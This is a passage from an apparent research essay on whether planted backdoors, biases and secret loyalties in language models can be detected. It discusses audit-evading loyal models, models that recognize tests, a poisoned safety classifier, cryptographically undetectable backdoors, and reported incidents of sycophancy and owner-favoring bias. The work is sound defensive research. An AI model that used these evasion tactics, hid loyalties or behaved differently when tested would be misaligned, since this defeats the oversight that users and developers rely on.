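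Haselhorst and colleagues also tested two publicly released Chinese models for signs of political censorship. The difference on sensitive questions about China was about 5 standard deviations for Qwen and less than 1 for DeepSeek, both well below the differences for most of the deliberately planted backdoors. They couldn't tell whether anybody had intended the behavior, because they could only compare each model before and after all of its later training.

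The methods also differ in what the defender must already have.

| Method | Clean model needed | Does the trigger have to appear in a prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences (Minder and colleagues) | The original or an earlier version | No |
| Sleeper-agent probes (MacDiarmid and colleagues) | None | Yes |
| Directions in the weights (Zhong and Raghunathan) | The original | Yes |
| Trigger words from the weights (Khilar) | The original and about five clean fine-tuned versions | No |
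| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A public model, possibly from another family | A similar prompt may be enough |

The clean model doesn't always have to be a close match. Minder and colleagues' agent did about as well when they compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before its chat training. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested their method on the suspect model's weights alone, without a clean model for comparison. It detected every backdoor in some models and did little better than chance in others.

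### Changes made during pretraining

If an attacker poisons the data from the start of pretraining, the original model is poisoned too, so subtracting it from the later model could cancel out the planted change. Even if it didn't, the constant shift that Minder and colleagues found would probably disappear. They could no longer read it reliably when ordinary text made up half of the fine-tuning data, and Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents were far more diluted, at less than 0.004 percent of the training text.

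Trigger recovery has a better chance, because attention to the trigger and sensitivity to fragments of it are properties of the finished model. It is less certain that a model would memorize a few hundred documents among many millions well enough to reproduce them. Microsoft's tests don't settle this, because they used backdoors its researchers had planted in existing models.

Some direct evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter version that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Probes that identify the language of a text still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and late layers, so a defender who monitored those layers for signs of French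 would have missed the backdoor.

*LLM Forensics* (2026), which studies the same family, finds that the triggers use language components the models already have, and that suppressing certain sparse features prevents the switch. The two findings may be compatible if the trigger's signal reaches those components only late in the calculation. But in both cases the researchers knew the trigger. *LLM Forensics* also notes that the released models didn't respond reliably to their triggers in early tests, perhaps because pretraining included so few examples.

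Activation matching would be the easiest method to adapt to a preference planted during pretraining, since the clean model can come from a different developer. But independently trained models also differ for reasons unrelated to tampering, particularly in what they refuse to answer, so the defender should expect more false leads. The method would also still miss a general preference for one company, because the copy would learn that preference from ordinary prompts. The defender may therefore learn more from the model's answers than from its weights.

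## What testing behavior from outside can find

A manipulation that changes a model's ordinary answers leaves a footprint in those answers. Anyone who can question the model can look for it, without access to the weights or training data. Banerjee and Aarne's argument that evaluators can find a consistent political bias relies on this, and it doesn't need the first two premises of the footprint argument.

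### Why repetition works

The tester needs a yes-or-no question to ask about each answer, such as whether it recommends a certain company. Suppose the result is yes with probability q for a clean model and q + δ for the manipulated one. If δ is small, one answer reveals almost nothing. But over n independent answers, the measured rate of yeses is typically within 1/(2√n) of the true rate, so the tester can begin to detect the difference once n is on the order of 1/δ².

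The tester can also limit the chance of a mistake. If they raise the alarm whenever the measured rate is above q + δ/2, that chance is at most e^(−nδ²/2), whether the model is clean or manipulated. With n = 6/δ² answers, this bound is just under 5 percent. For a gap of δ = 0.02, that takes 15,000 answers.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the manipulator produced the change, so clever engineering inside the model doesn't help hide it. But the tester needs to know q, which requires a clean reference, and has to think of the right question and be able to check the answers in a reasonable time. The model also has to behave the same way with the tester as with other users. If all these conditions hold, a patient tester will eventually detect a large expressed effect.

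### Rare changes and faint ones

A manipulator can keep the gap small by changing very few answers or by changing many answers very slightly. The table gives the number of answers a tester needs in each case. A glaring change is an answer that a clean model would never give, and the figures for glaring changes assume the tester wants a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. The figures for faint changes assume that the clean model says yes exactly half the time, and that the tester accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 20 percent risk of missing the change.

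| Change | Size | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Glaring, on some inputs | 10% of inputs | 29 |
| Glaring, on some inputs | 1% of inputs | 299 |
| Glaring, on some inputs | 0.0001% of inputs | 3 million |
| Faint, on every input | From 50% to 60% | 194 |
| Faint, on every input | From 50% to 52% | 4,900 |
| Faint, on every input | From 50% to 50.1% | 2 million |

A tester needs only one obviously abnormal answer to detect a manipulation, so if such answers are ten times rarer, finding one takes about ten times as many questions. A subtle change that is ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many questions to detect, because any single answer could have come from either the original or the manipulated model.

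Testers need far fewer answers if they know which topic to ask about. Suppose a manipulation raises a company's share of laptop recommendations from 20 to 40 percent, and one in a hundred random questions is about laptops. A tester who knows the original rate and asks only about laptops needs about 36 answers to detect the change. A tester who asks random questions would need about 3,600 answers to get 36 about laptops.

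A small change can still matter if enough people encounter it. If a billion people each asked the model one question, such as which laptop to buy or how to vote, and the chance of it giving a particular answer had risen from 50 to 50.1 percent, about a million of them would get a different answer.

Testing at that level needn't be expensive, since 2 million answers at a tenth of a cent each would cost $2,000. Establishing the baseline is a bigger obstacle. A tester can attribute a shift of 0.1 points to manipulation only if they know the clean rate more precisely than that, and a legitimate update or a slightly different choice of questions could easily move the rate by more than 0.1 points.

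In *Loyalty Capture*, Eric So and Alex Imas (2026) give a real example of how hard it is to establish faint effects. They asked models from eight companies how much of a planned investment, such as a research program, a fictional company should cut. In some trials, the chief executive would miss a $250,000 bonus unless the company cut spending, while in others the bonus was already safe. The trials also varied in whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

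When the bonus was at stake, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1 percent of the budget, compared with 4.3 percent for models reporting to the auditor. So and Imas attribute the 3.8-point difference to the reporting relationship. By their test, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in the expected direction about 6.5 percent of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5 percent threshold. About 2,500 of the experiment's 5,757 trials contributed to this comparison.

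The design explains part of the difficulty. So and Imas had to compare two differences, which means estimating four averages, each with its own noise. Detecting a gap this way takes about 16 times as many answers in total as detecting a gap of the same size between one rate and a known baseline. A test for loyalty often needs such a design because the tester has to separate special treatment of one person from the model's general habits.

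### The update that users liked

A broad change in behavior passed OpenAI's tests in 2025 even though nobody was trying to hide it. An update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, released on April 24 and 25, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

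OpenAI could compare the new version of the model with the previous one, and it had tried the new version on a small number of users. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions. By Sunday, April 27, after two days of monitoring that included user feedback, the problem was clear, and the company began a full rollback on Monday.

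The repetition argument covers only effects that somebody knows how to measure. In this case, a trial with more users would not have helped, because people often rate agreeable answers highly. It might only have made OpenAI more confident in the update. A manipulator could exploit the same weakness by choosing a bias that users enjoy.

A tester who checks a model for changes in 1,000 qualities instead of one needs a much stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, but this only about triples the number of answers needed for each quality, and the tester can score the same answers for many qualities. Thinking of the qualities to check is harder. The public has an advantage over a test team here, because millions of people use a model for purposes that its developer didn't foresee. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not fully recognized how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

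ChatGPT's users could also use their memory of how the model had behaved the week before as a rough baseline. They might have been much slower to notice the same change if it had arrived in small steps over a year.

### The edit that appeared everywhere

A few weeks later, a change to the chatbot Grok was obvious within a day. xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops Grok, said that someone had made an unauthorized change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and was made to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives with each user's message. That day, as Newsday (2025) reported, Grok answered posts about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service with commentary on "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk has often promoted.

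Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, showed Grok a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got an answer about South African farmers. A normal chatbot would almost never answer that way, so a single question showed that something was wrong. Golbeck also noticed that Grok kept making nearly identical points, although chatbots' answers usually vary. She concluded that somebody had hard-coded the response and that it was appearing far more often than intended.

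xAI did not disclose the text of the edit, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, so its length is unknown. The company gave more detail about another incident that July, when Grok made antisemitic remarks. KEYT, a local television station, reported that xAI blamed a few short instructions, including one that told Grok it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The change had been active for 16 hours.

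A few sentences in a prompt can therefore alter a model's answers on many subjects without changing its weights. This is another counterexample to premise 1, but the argument's conclusion still held in this case because the effects were obvious. However, both this incident and OpenAI's became public because they were conspicuous, so they don't show how often people make subtler changes that go unnoticed.

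After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts for public review and to have a team watch around the clock for problems "not caught by automated systems", as CNBC Africa quoted the company. Published prompts could give outsiders a clean reference for one part of the system, but only if they are complete. The blogger Simon Willison found that one of the instructions xAI blamed in July did not appear in the history of its published prompts.

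### Was it planted?

In both incidents, users first saw a familiar chatbot behave strangely. The companies established from internal records that one incident came from ordinary training and the other from a deliberate edit. xAI could give the time of the edit almost to the minute, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted that the company didn't say who had made it.

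Without such records, a bias is weak evidence of manipulation, because ordinary training produces biases too. The models that So and Imas tested were ordinary commercial ones, instructed to be objective and never told to favor the chief executive. Yet in a follow-up experiment, the prospect of a missed bonus raised the recommended cuts by 12.2 points when the bonus was the model's supervisor's and by 4.2 points when it was another executive's. An auditor who found this pattern in a company's AI adviser might reasonably suspect the chief executive of tampering. However, three of the eight models in the main experiment showed no significant tendency to favor the chief executive.

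A model can show something like loyalty to a named person by accident. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarizes Kwon and colleagues' proposals, xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from.

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on GreaterWrong, gives several reasons why a model might become loyal to its maker by accident. A model that knows who made it can easily represent the goal of serving its maker. Serving the head of the company might also have earned high scores in training. And people and fictional characters are often loyal to their creators, so a model may pick up the habit from its training text. If accidental loyalties are common,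 planted ones will be harder to detect, particularly when the principal appears often in the training data.

A tester who finds a bias in a model can't assume that somebody planted it, because models also acquire biases by accident. Suppose somebody has planted a bias toward a certain company in one model out of 1,000, and 5 percent of the others have acquired a similar bias by accident. If a tester finds the bias in one of these models, the chance that somebody planted it is only about 2 percent.

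The essay treats a loyalty as more incriminating if it seems designed for concealment. Suppose half of planted biases disappear whenever a question looks like a test, but only one in 1,000 accidental biases does. If a tester finds a bias that disappears in this way, the chance that someone planted it rises to about 91 percent. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how rarely accidental biases disappear under testing. Still, a tester who wants to know whether someone planted a bias should probably study when it appears as well as how large it is.

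Planting a loyalty can also leave traces outside the model, such as access logs, altered training data and records of code changes. In the hidden-objective auditing game, auditors identified the planted goal after finding the training data that produced it. Traces like these are probably better evidence of intent than anything the model does.

How much attribution matters depends on the defender's goal. OpenAI could withdraw its update without deciding whether anybody was to blame, but deterring people through the threat of punishment works only if investigators can connect the bias to a person.

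### Would a loyal model give itself away?

A loyalty might be easier to find if it spread beyond the situations its designer intended. It might, because training is hard to control. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that an attacker has to solve a version of the alignment problem, which is to give a model exactly the goals one intends. An attacker who gets this slightly wrong may produce a model that is loyal to the wrong people or in the wrong situations.

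The persona experiments show how obvious such an error could be. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a case in which a model trained on outdated bird names cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Anyone who asked that model about technology would have noticed. After the first Grok incident, Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that it isn't easy to make a language model spread one person's ideology quickly.

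The evidence from models built to be loyal is less encouraging for defenders, because it shows that spillover is possible but not inevitable. One variant in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* also favored politicians who resembled the intended one, in up to 19 of 100 test conversations, but the main models did so in at most 1 of 100. The sentiments that Draganov and colleagues planted also mostly stayed on their subject.

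A tester who asks about the right subject can still find a loyalty that doesn't affect the model's behavior on other subjects. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* reports that audits of Draganov and colleagues' models partly succeeded where filtering the training data had failed, and that direct questions worked particularly well. A model trained to favor the United Kingdom might name it as its favorite country. Audits did worse on versions in which the preference depended on a trigger. A strategically loyal model might also reveal less when questioned.

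An attacker can also test for spillover before anyone else does, and if a first attempt produces a model that praises every authoritarian government, discard it and try again. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* warns that attackers who know the auditors' techniques can keep refining a model until it passes. Spillover is therefore most useful for catching attackers who are careless, as perhaps in Grok's case, or who don't know what the auditors will ask.

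A loyal model may need to recognize its principal, so testers can try impersonating the principal instead of waiting for spillover. They could make the same harmful request in many people's names and see whether the model is more likely to help one of them. The essay's author expects a competent attacker to prepare for obvious versions of this test, so the impersonation would have to be realistic. The model might also require a password or private knowledge that the tester doesn't have.

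If there are 25 likely principals, testing each in 100 situations, with 20 conversations per combination, would take 50,000 conversations. Adding 2,000 lower-priority principals would raise the total to about 4 million. Twenty conversations per combination would reliably reveal only behavior that appears at least 14 percent of the time. The tester also needs matched controls, because in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* some untampered models gave loyal-looking answers when auditors pushed them hard enough. A large AI company could probably afford 50,000 automated conversations, but most outside auditors would have to choose their situations carefully.

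### Does narrow mean harmless?

A manipulation can survive patient testing because it is rare, because it is faint, or because nobody thought to measure it. The sycophantic update was neither rare nor faint, but nobody had thought to measure it. The corollary of the footprint argument is therefore wrong that a hidden manipulation must be narrow, which is its reason for concluding that such a manipulation can do little harm.

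The second part fails because harm depends on the stakes of the affected answers as well as their number. Two manipulations of a model that gives a billion answers could each do $10 million in damage. One shifts a choice between two products from 50 to 50.1 percent in every answer, which changes a million purchases and costs each of those buyers $10. The other affects a single answer and costs somebody the full $10 million. A tester would need about 2 million answers to detect the first, but about 3 billion random questions for a good chance of seeing the second.

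A rare behavior can also occur many times when a model has many users. A behavior that appears in one conversation in a million would occur about 1,000 times in a billion conversations, but a tester who asked 100,000 random questions would have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it.

The corollary is more plausible for manipulators who need many small effects, such as a company that wants to sell more laptops. It fails when a single decision matters a great deal, as with the drone that doesn't engage on the battlefield. A secretly loyal model might need to misbehave only once, while helping to train its successor, if that were enough to pass on its loyalty.

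But high stakes can also help testers decide where to look. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* points out that a model can't pass on its loyalty without interacting with the process that develops new models, so defenders can predict where to concentrate their monitoring. Suppose one request in a million concerns the training of a successor, and the loyal model misbehaves in 30 percent of those cases. A tester would need about 10 million random requests for a 95 percent chance of seeing the misbehavior, but only nine if every request simulated the training of a successor. Narrow manipulations are therefore much easier to find when the defender can guess which situations an attacker would care about.

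This assumes that the model can't distinguish simulations from real use. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists models' ability to recognize tests as a general problem for behavioral evaluations. If the loyal model recognized 99 percent of the simulations and behaved well in those, the tester would need about 1,000 simulations instead of nine, which is still practical. For a faint bias, the same recognition rate would shrink the measured gap to a hundredth of its size, so the tester would need 10,000 times as many answers. If the model recognized every test, or misbehaved only when given a password, repeating the tests would not help.

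Defenders can avoid relying on simulations by monitoring the model in actual use, where the real trigger and stakes are present. The same research agenda suggests that robust monitoring could restrict a secretly loyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions. That would bring the corollary closer to true. But the monitor is often a language model too, and an attacker with access to the training process could tamper with both. The agenda cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier. The classifier lost so little robustness that ordinary adversarial testing could miss the backdoor. The agenda therefore recommends that governments obtain their evaluation tools independently of the systems they evaluate.

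## Manipulations that cannot be detected in principle

Better tools would probably catch many of the manipulations that escape detection today. Researchers have proved that some others cannot be detected by any test unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attacker, or can solve problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. These proofs refute the strong version of the footprint argument for latent breadth, but not for expressed breadth.

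### Hats and tennis balls

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs. The labels were still correct, and a cat in a hat is a plausible picture. But models trained on these photographs became more likely to classify any picture containing a hat as a cat.

Other triggers occur without any tampering. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model label the picture a tennis ball, whatever else it shows. A detector can't distinguish the planted hat from the natural tennis ball, because both are small features that strongly influence the label. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defense has to rely on some assumption about the data or the attack. Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures, for example, depend on a network representing poisoned and clean examples differently. Other defenses depend on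 the trigger being small.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average score for the correct label on examples with a certain feature, after training on k other examples with that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The "correct" label for a poisoned example is the one the attacker assigned. The score should be low with no poisoned examples and high with all of them, so it has to rise steeply somewhere in between. If the attacker's trigger was weaker than some natural feature, the attacker could have used that feature instead.

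Under this assumption, the poisoned examples are guaranteed to be the only solution to an optimization problem if the trigger is stronger than every other feature with the same number of examples, by more than the estimation error. Solving the problem exactly takes too long, so Khaddaj and colleagues approximated the solution and removed the most suspicious examples. In eight tests on CIFAR-10, the retrained models were about as accurate on images with the trigger as on clean ones. Their accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Each test required training 100,000 small models, which would be infeasible for a large language model.

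In one test, where 5 percent of the data was poisoned, the assumption failed at first because the models used for the estimates had each trained on half the data. That half already contained so much poison that another poisoned image made no difference. Training the models on 30 percent of the data fixed this. The assumption also suits backdoors better than faint biases. A planted preference that raises a company's share of recommendations from 20 to 22 percent would be much weaker than many natural features of text.

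### Does the defender have to know the objective?

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues made the related claim that nobody can defend a language model against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective, because the model already contains a nearly infinite number of harmless conditional behaviors. For example, a prompt that begins with "Respond Spanish:" gets an answer in Spanish. A search for phrases that change the model's behavior would find a great many harmless ones.

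This is too strong as a claim about detection. Khilar's method and activation matching both found signs of backdoors without information about what the backdoors did, at least in recently fine-tuned models. The claim is more convincing about interpretation, because a defender who finds a conditional behavior needs some idea of what an attacker might want before calling it malicious.

Knowing the objective may not be enough to find the trigger. Hughes and colleagues planted backdoors in six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, then searched for the triggers, knowing what behavior to look for. They could easily tell that the models were "weird". But two methods that search for prompts producing the bad behavior found only general ways around the models' safety training, never the planted trigger. A third method, which measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusal,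 recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time.

### Backdoors protected by cryptography

A precise definition of "clean" doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a clean model as one that the honest training procedure would produce. In the paper's example, a bank buys a loan classifier from a dishonest company. The company keeps a secret key, which it uses to sell applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

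The backdoor is undetectable if no test that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish the company's classifier from a clean one. For every such test, the difference

|P(the test flags a backdoored model) − P(the test flags a clean model)|

must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the key length n grows. A test that flags 60 percent of backdoored models is useless if it also flags 60 percent of clean ones.

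Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that any classifier can be given a backdoor such that a tester who can only submit inputs and see outputs can't find even one input on which the clean and backdoored versions disagree. Seeing inputs that other people used to trigger the backdoor doesn't enable the tester to create new ones. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography relies on the same unproven assumption.

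A second result holds even if the tester also has the weights and the training data. This guarantee is much stronger, but it applies only to neural networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are infeasible to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems. For another type, the proof assumes that nobody can efficiently find a small group of points, all connected to each other, hidden in a large random graph.

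The second result holds even if the company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Two honest training runs also use different random numbers, so differences throughout the first layer are normal. Premise 2 of the footprint argument fails here even though the tampering can affect every weight in that layer.

These are the clearest counterexamples to the strong version of the argument. The company can change the decision on nearly any application, so latent breadth is almost total, but expressed breadth is almost zero because ordinary applications almost never contain a valid trigger. If one random input in 2¹²⁸ contained a trigger, a tester trying a billion inputs per second would need about 10²² years on average to find one. A clean copy of the model wouldn't help, since both copies would give the same output on every input the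 tester could find. The Conformal Separability Test avoids this difficulty only by assuming that the defender already has a triggered input.

### How far the results extend

The full-weights result doesn't cover the models people use today. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the result requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, which provides an exact standard for what a clean model looks like. Nobody has such a standard for weights produced by ordinary training. This is only partly reassuring, because a defender who doesn't know how clean weights are distributed also has difficulty recognizing abnormal ones.

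*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the full-weights guarantee to neural networks in general and to language models. The result assumes that developers obfuscate every model before releasing it, rewriting it so that it behaves the same way but nobody can understand how it works. Honest developers would have to do this too, because otherwise the obfuscation would itself be suspicious. The type of obfuscation required is still impractical, according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. For language models, the result also assumes a method for hiding messages in ordinary text.

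*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a more recent result that holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. It applies to deep networks whose first layer is random, fixed and much narrower than the input, and whose later layers don't stretch or shrink differences too much. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, no test for the backdoor can beat guessing by more than about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. When n is a million and m is 100, that is about one percentage point.

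For any input, this backdoor lets whoever holds its key find a different input that produces nearly the same output. Clean networks contain such pairs too, but Bogdanov and colleagues show that finding one without the key is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The backdoored network is therefore almost the same as a clean one, except that somebody can find these pairs, so the network itself may contain very little for a detector to find.

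| Result | What the tester has | Models covered | What undetectability assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Answers only | Any classifier | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Weights and training data | One hidden layer with random features | Hard lattice or hidden-group problems |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weights | Obfuscated neural networks and language models | One-way functions and secure obfuscation; also hidden messages for language models |
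| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | No cryptographic assumption |

### A game with a rare trigger

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognize a trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean classifier and a distribution of inputs.
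2. Chance selects one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker alters the classifier so that it gives a different answer to the trigger, while changing its answers to no more than a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean classifier with a random input or the altered classifier with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can inspect the classifier completely but has no clean copy. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor. For instance, the attacker could start with a classifier that already treats one input as an exception and move the exception to a different input. The original and altered classifiers would then look equally normal.

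With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on ε and on the VC dimension, d, which measures how flexible a type of classifier is. It is the largest number of inputs to which that type of classifier can give every possible combination of answers. A rule that says yes to every number above some cutoff has a VC dimension of 1. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is

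max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ(dε) means a quantity roughly proportional to dε. Detection is therefore reliable only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender can achieve this by training new classifiers on small samples of the suspect classifier's answers and having them vote on the input. Suppose d is 1,000 and the attacker has changed one answer in a million. A sample of 200,000 answers has at most a 20 percent chance of including a changed one. A classifier trained on 200,000 unchanged answers is wrong about a random input at most 0.5 percent of the time. With enough samples, the defender is right at least 98.5 percent of the time.

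A wider change helps the attacker in this game, contrary to the footprint argument. When the attacker changes more answers, more of the samples contain changed answers, and the new classifiers learn them. Activation matching misses general preferences for the same reason. The theorem has limited relevance to passwords, though. A long password is rare enough, but an attacker chooses it deliberately, while the game picks the trigger at random.

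The voting procedure can also take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defense exists whenever a type of classifier is efficiently learnable from examples. But they also proved that, assuming one-way functions and secure obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defense for polynomial-size circuits, which can represent practically any efficient computation on fixed-size inputs. No efficient defender can then do noticeably better than guessing, even if the attacker has changed the answer to only one input.

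In decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, even a very narrow change leaves a clear structural trace if the inputs are uniformly random. Suppose the attacker changes at most one answer in a trillion. The trigger must then pass through at least 20 questions in either the clean tree or the altered one, because if both series were shorter, the change would affect too many inputs. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, fewer than one random input in 1,000 goes that deep. An input that does is probably a trigger, so the defender only has to count the questions.

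Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors mainly as an analogy for AI systems that behave well only when they recognize training. They acknowledge that such a system is not constrained by a randomly chosen trigger. But its developers would have the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in the game lacks. In the impossibility proof, a defender who knew one secret used to build the altered classifier could easily recognize the trigger.

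### What poisoned examples can't hide

An attacker who can only supply training examples probably can't get the same cryptographic protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples (for a language model, the responses it learns to give). If training installs the rule, the model has learned to distinguish triggers from other inputs, and a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training to learn the same distinction. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way.

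Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret rule. With a simple rule and 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models recognized new triggers with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 percent. With a cryptographically hard rule, both sides stayed near 50 percent, no better than guessing. The attacker's models did much better on the examples they had trained on, so they had apparently memorized those examples without learning the rule.

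The theorem is about reconstructing a known backdoor's trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The defender also needs representative examples of triggers, which are hard to obtain before an attack. But after an attacker has used a complicated trigger many times, the defender might learn to block the remaining variations. Planting documents doesn't give an attacker enough control over the model or its training to insert the cryptographic backdoors discussed above, so those are mainly a concern with insiders and with companies that supply finished models.

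### Large effects are still detectable

These results don't apply to manipulations that substantially change ordinary answers. If backdoored models recommended a company more often than honestly trained ones, counting recommendations would distinguish the two, so the backdoor would be detectable. An undetectable backdoor can therefore change ordinary behavior only in ways that are almost indistinguishable from the variation between honest training runs. The repetition argument still holds under its usual conditions.

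Even a perfectly hidden backdoor can leave evidence if its owner uses it often. Suppose the bank makes 100,000 loans and expects 5 percent of borrowers to default. If 1,000 borrowers bought approval from the dishonest company and half of them default, the bank sees about 450 more defaults than expected, far more than the typical chance variation of about 70. If only ten bought approval, the effect is too small to notice. The bank can see that something is wrong without understanding the trigger, as long as it knows the normal default rate.

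The impossibility results also concern the worst case, in which a sufficiently capable attacker can defeat every efficient test under certain conditions. They don't show that ordinary backdoors can do this. Most backdoors that researchers have planted in language models left traces that some method could find. An attacker who can use cryptography might hide a backdoor much better, but nobody has proved the full-weights guarantee for ordinary, unobfuscated language models.

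### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their approach builds on an older method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program usually adds correctly but might have been tampered with to give a wrong answer for 17 + 25. The user picks a random number, such as 60, and asks for 17 + 60 and 25 − 60 instead. Adding the results, 77 and −35, gives 42. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer. Corrupting the answer to 17 + 25 achieves nothing, because the user almost never asks for that sum.

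Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar methods work for several kinds of prediction problem. If the correct answer is close to a weighted sum of the inputs, the defender can choose random inputs that lie on a straight line with the suspicious one and use the model's answers to them to estimate the correct answer for the suspicious input. Each random input looks like an ordinary one, so the attacker can't corrupt the answers to many of them without making the model visibly inaccurate. Other versions work for polynomials and for some functions with yes-or-no answers, including shallow decision trees. The defender needs to know that the real problem has one of these structures, but doesn't have to trust the model, because they can check its average accuracy on a random sample.

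The guarantees can require strict conditions. With 100 input variables, the basic method for weighted sums keeps its answers within 1 unit of a clean model's only if the original model is accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs. A more advanced version amplifies errors less but assumes that errors in the real data are not malicious.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues propose two other defenses. The customer can supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the company used them, which prevents the tampering behind the full-weights result. This works if the customer is only paying for computing power, but is harder to apply when the customer also relies on the company to design the training. The customer can also add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. This neutralizes triggers that are small compared with the noise, but a company that knows how much noise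 to expect can design larger triggers.

The method for correcting the addition program would work on a language model only if the model's answers had a comparable structure. The rules of arithmetic connect 17 + 25 to other sums, but nobody knows how to use a model's answers to random questions to work out which laptop a user should buy.
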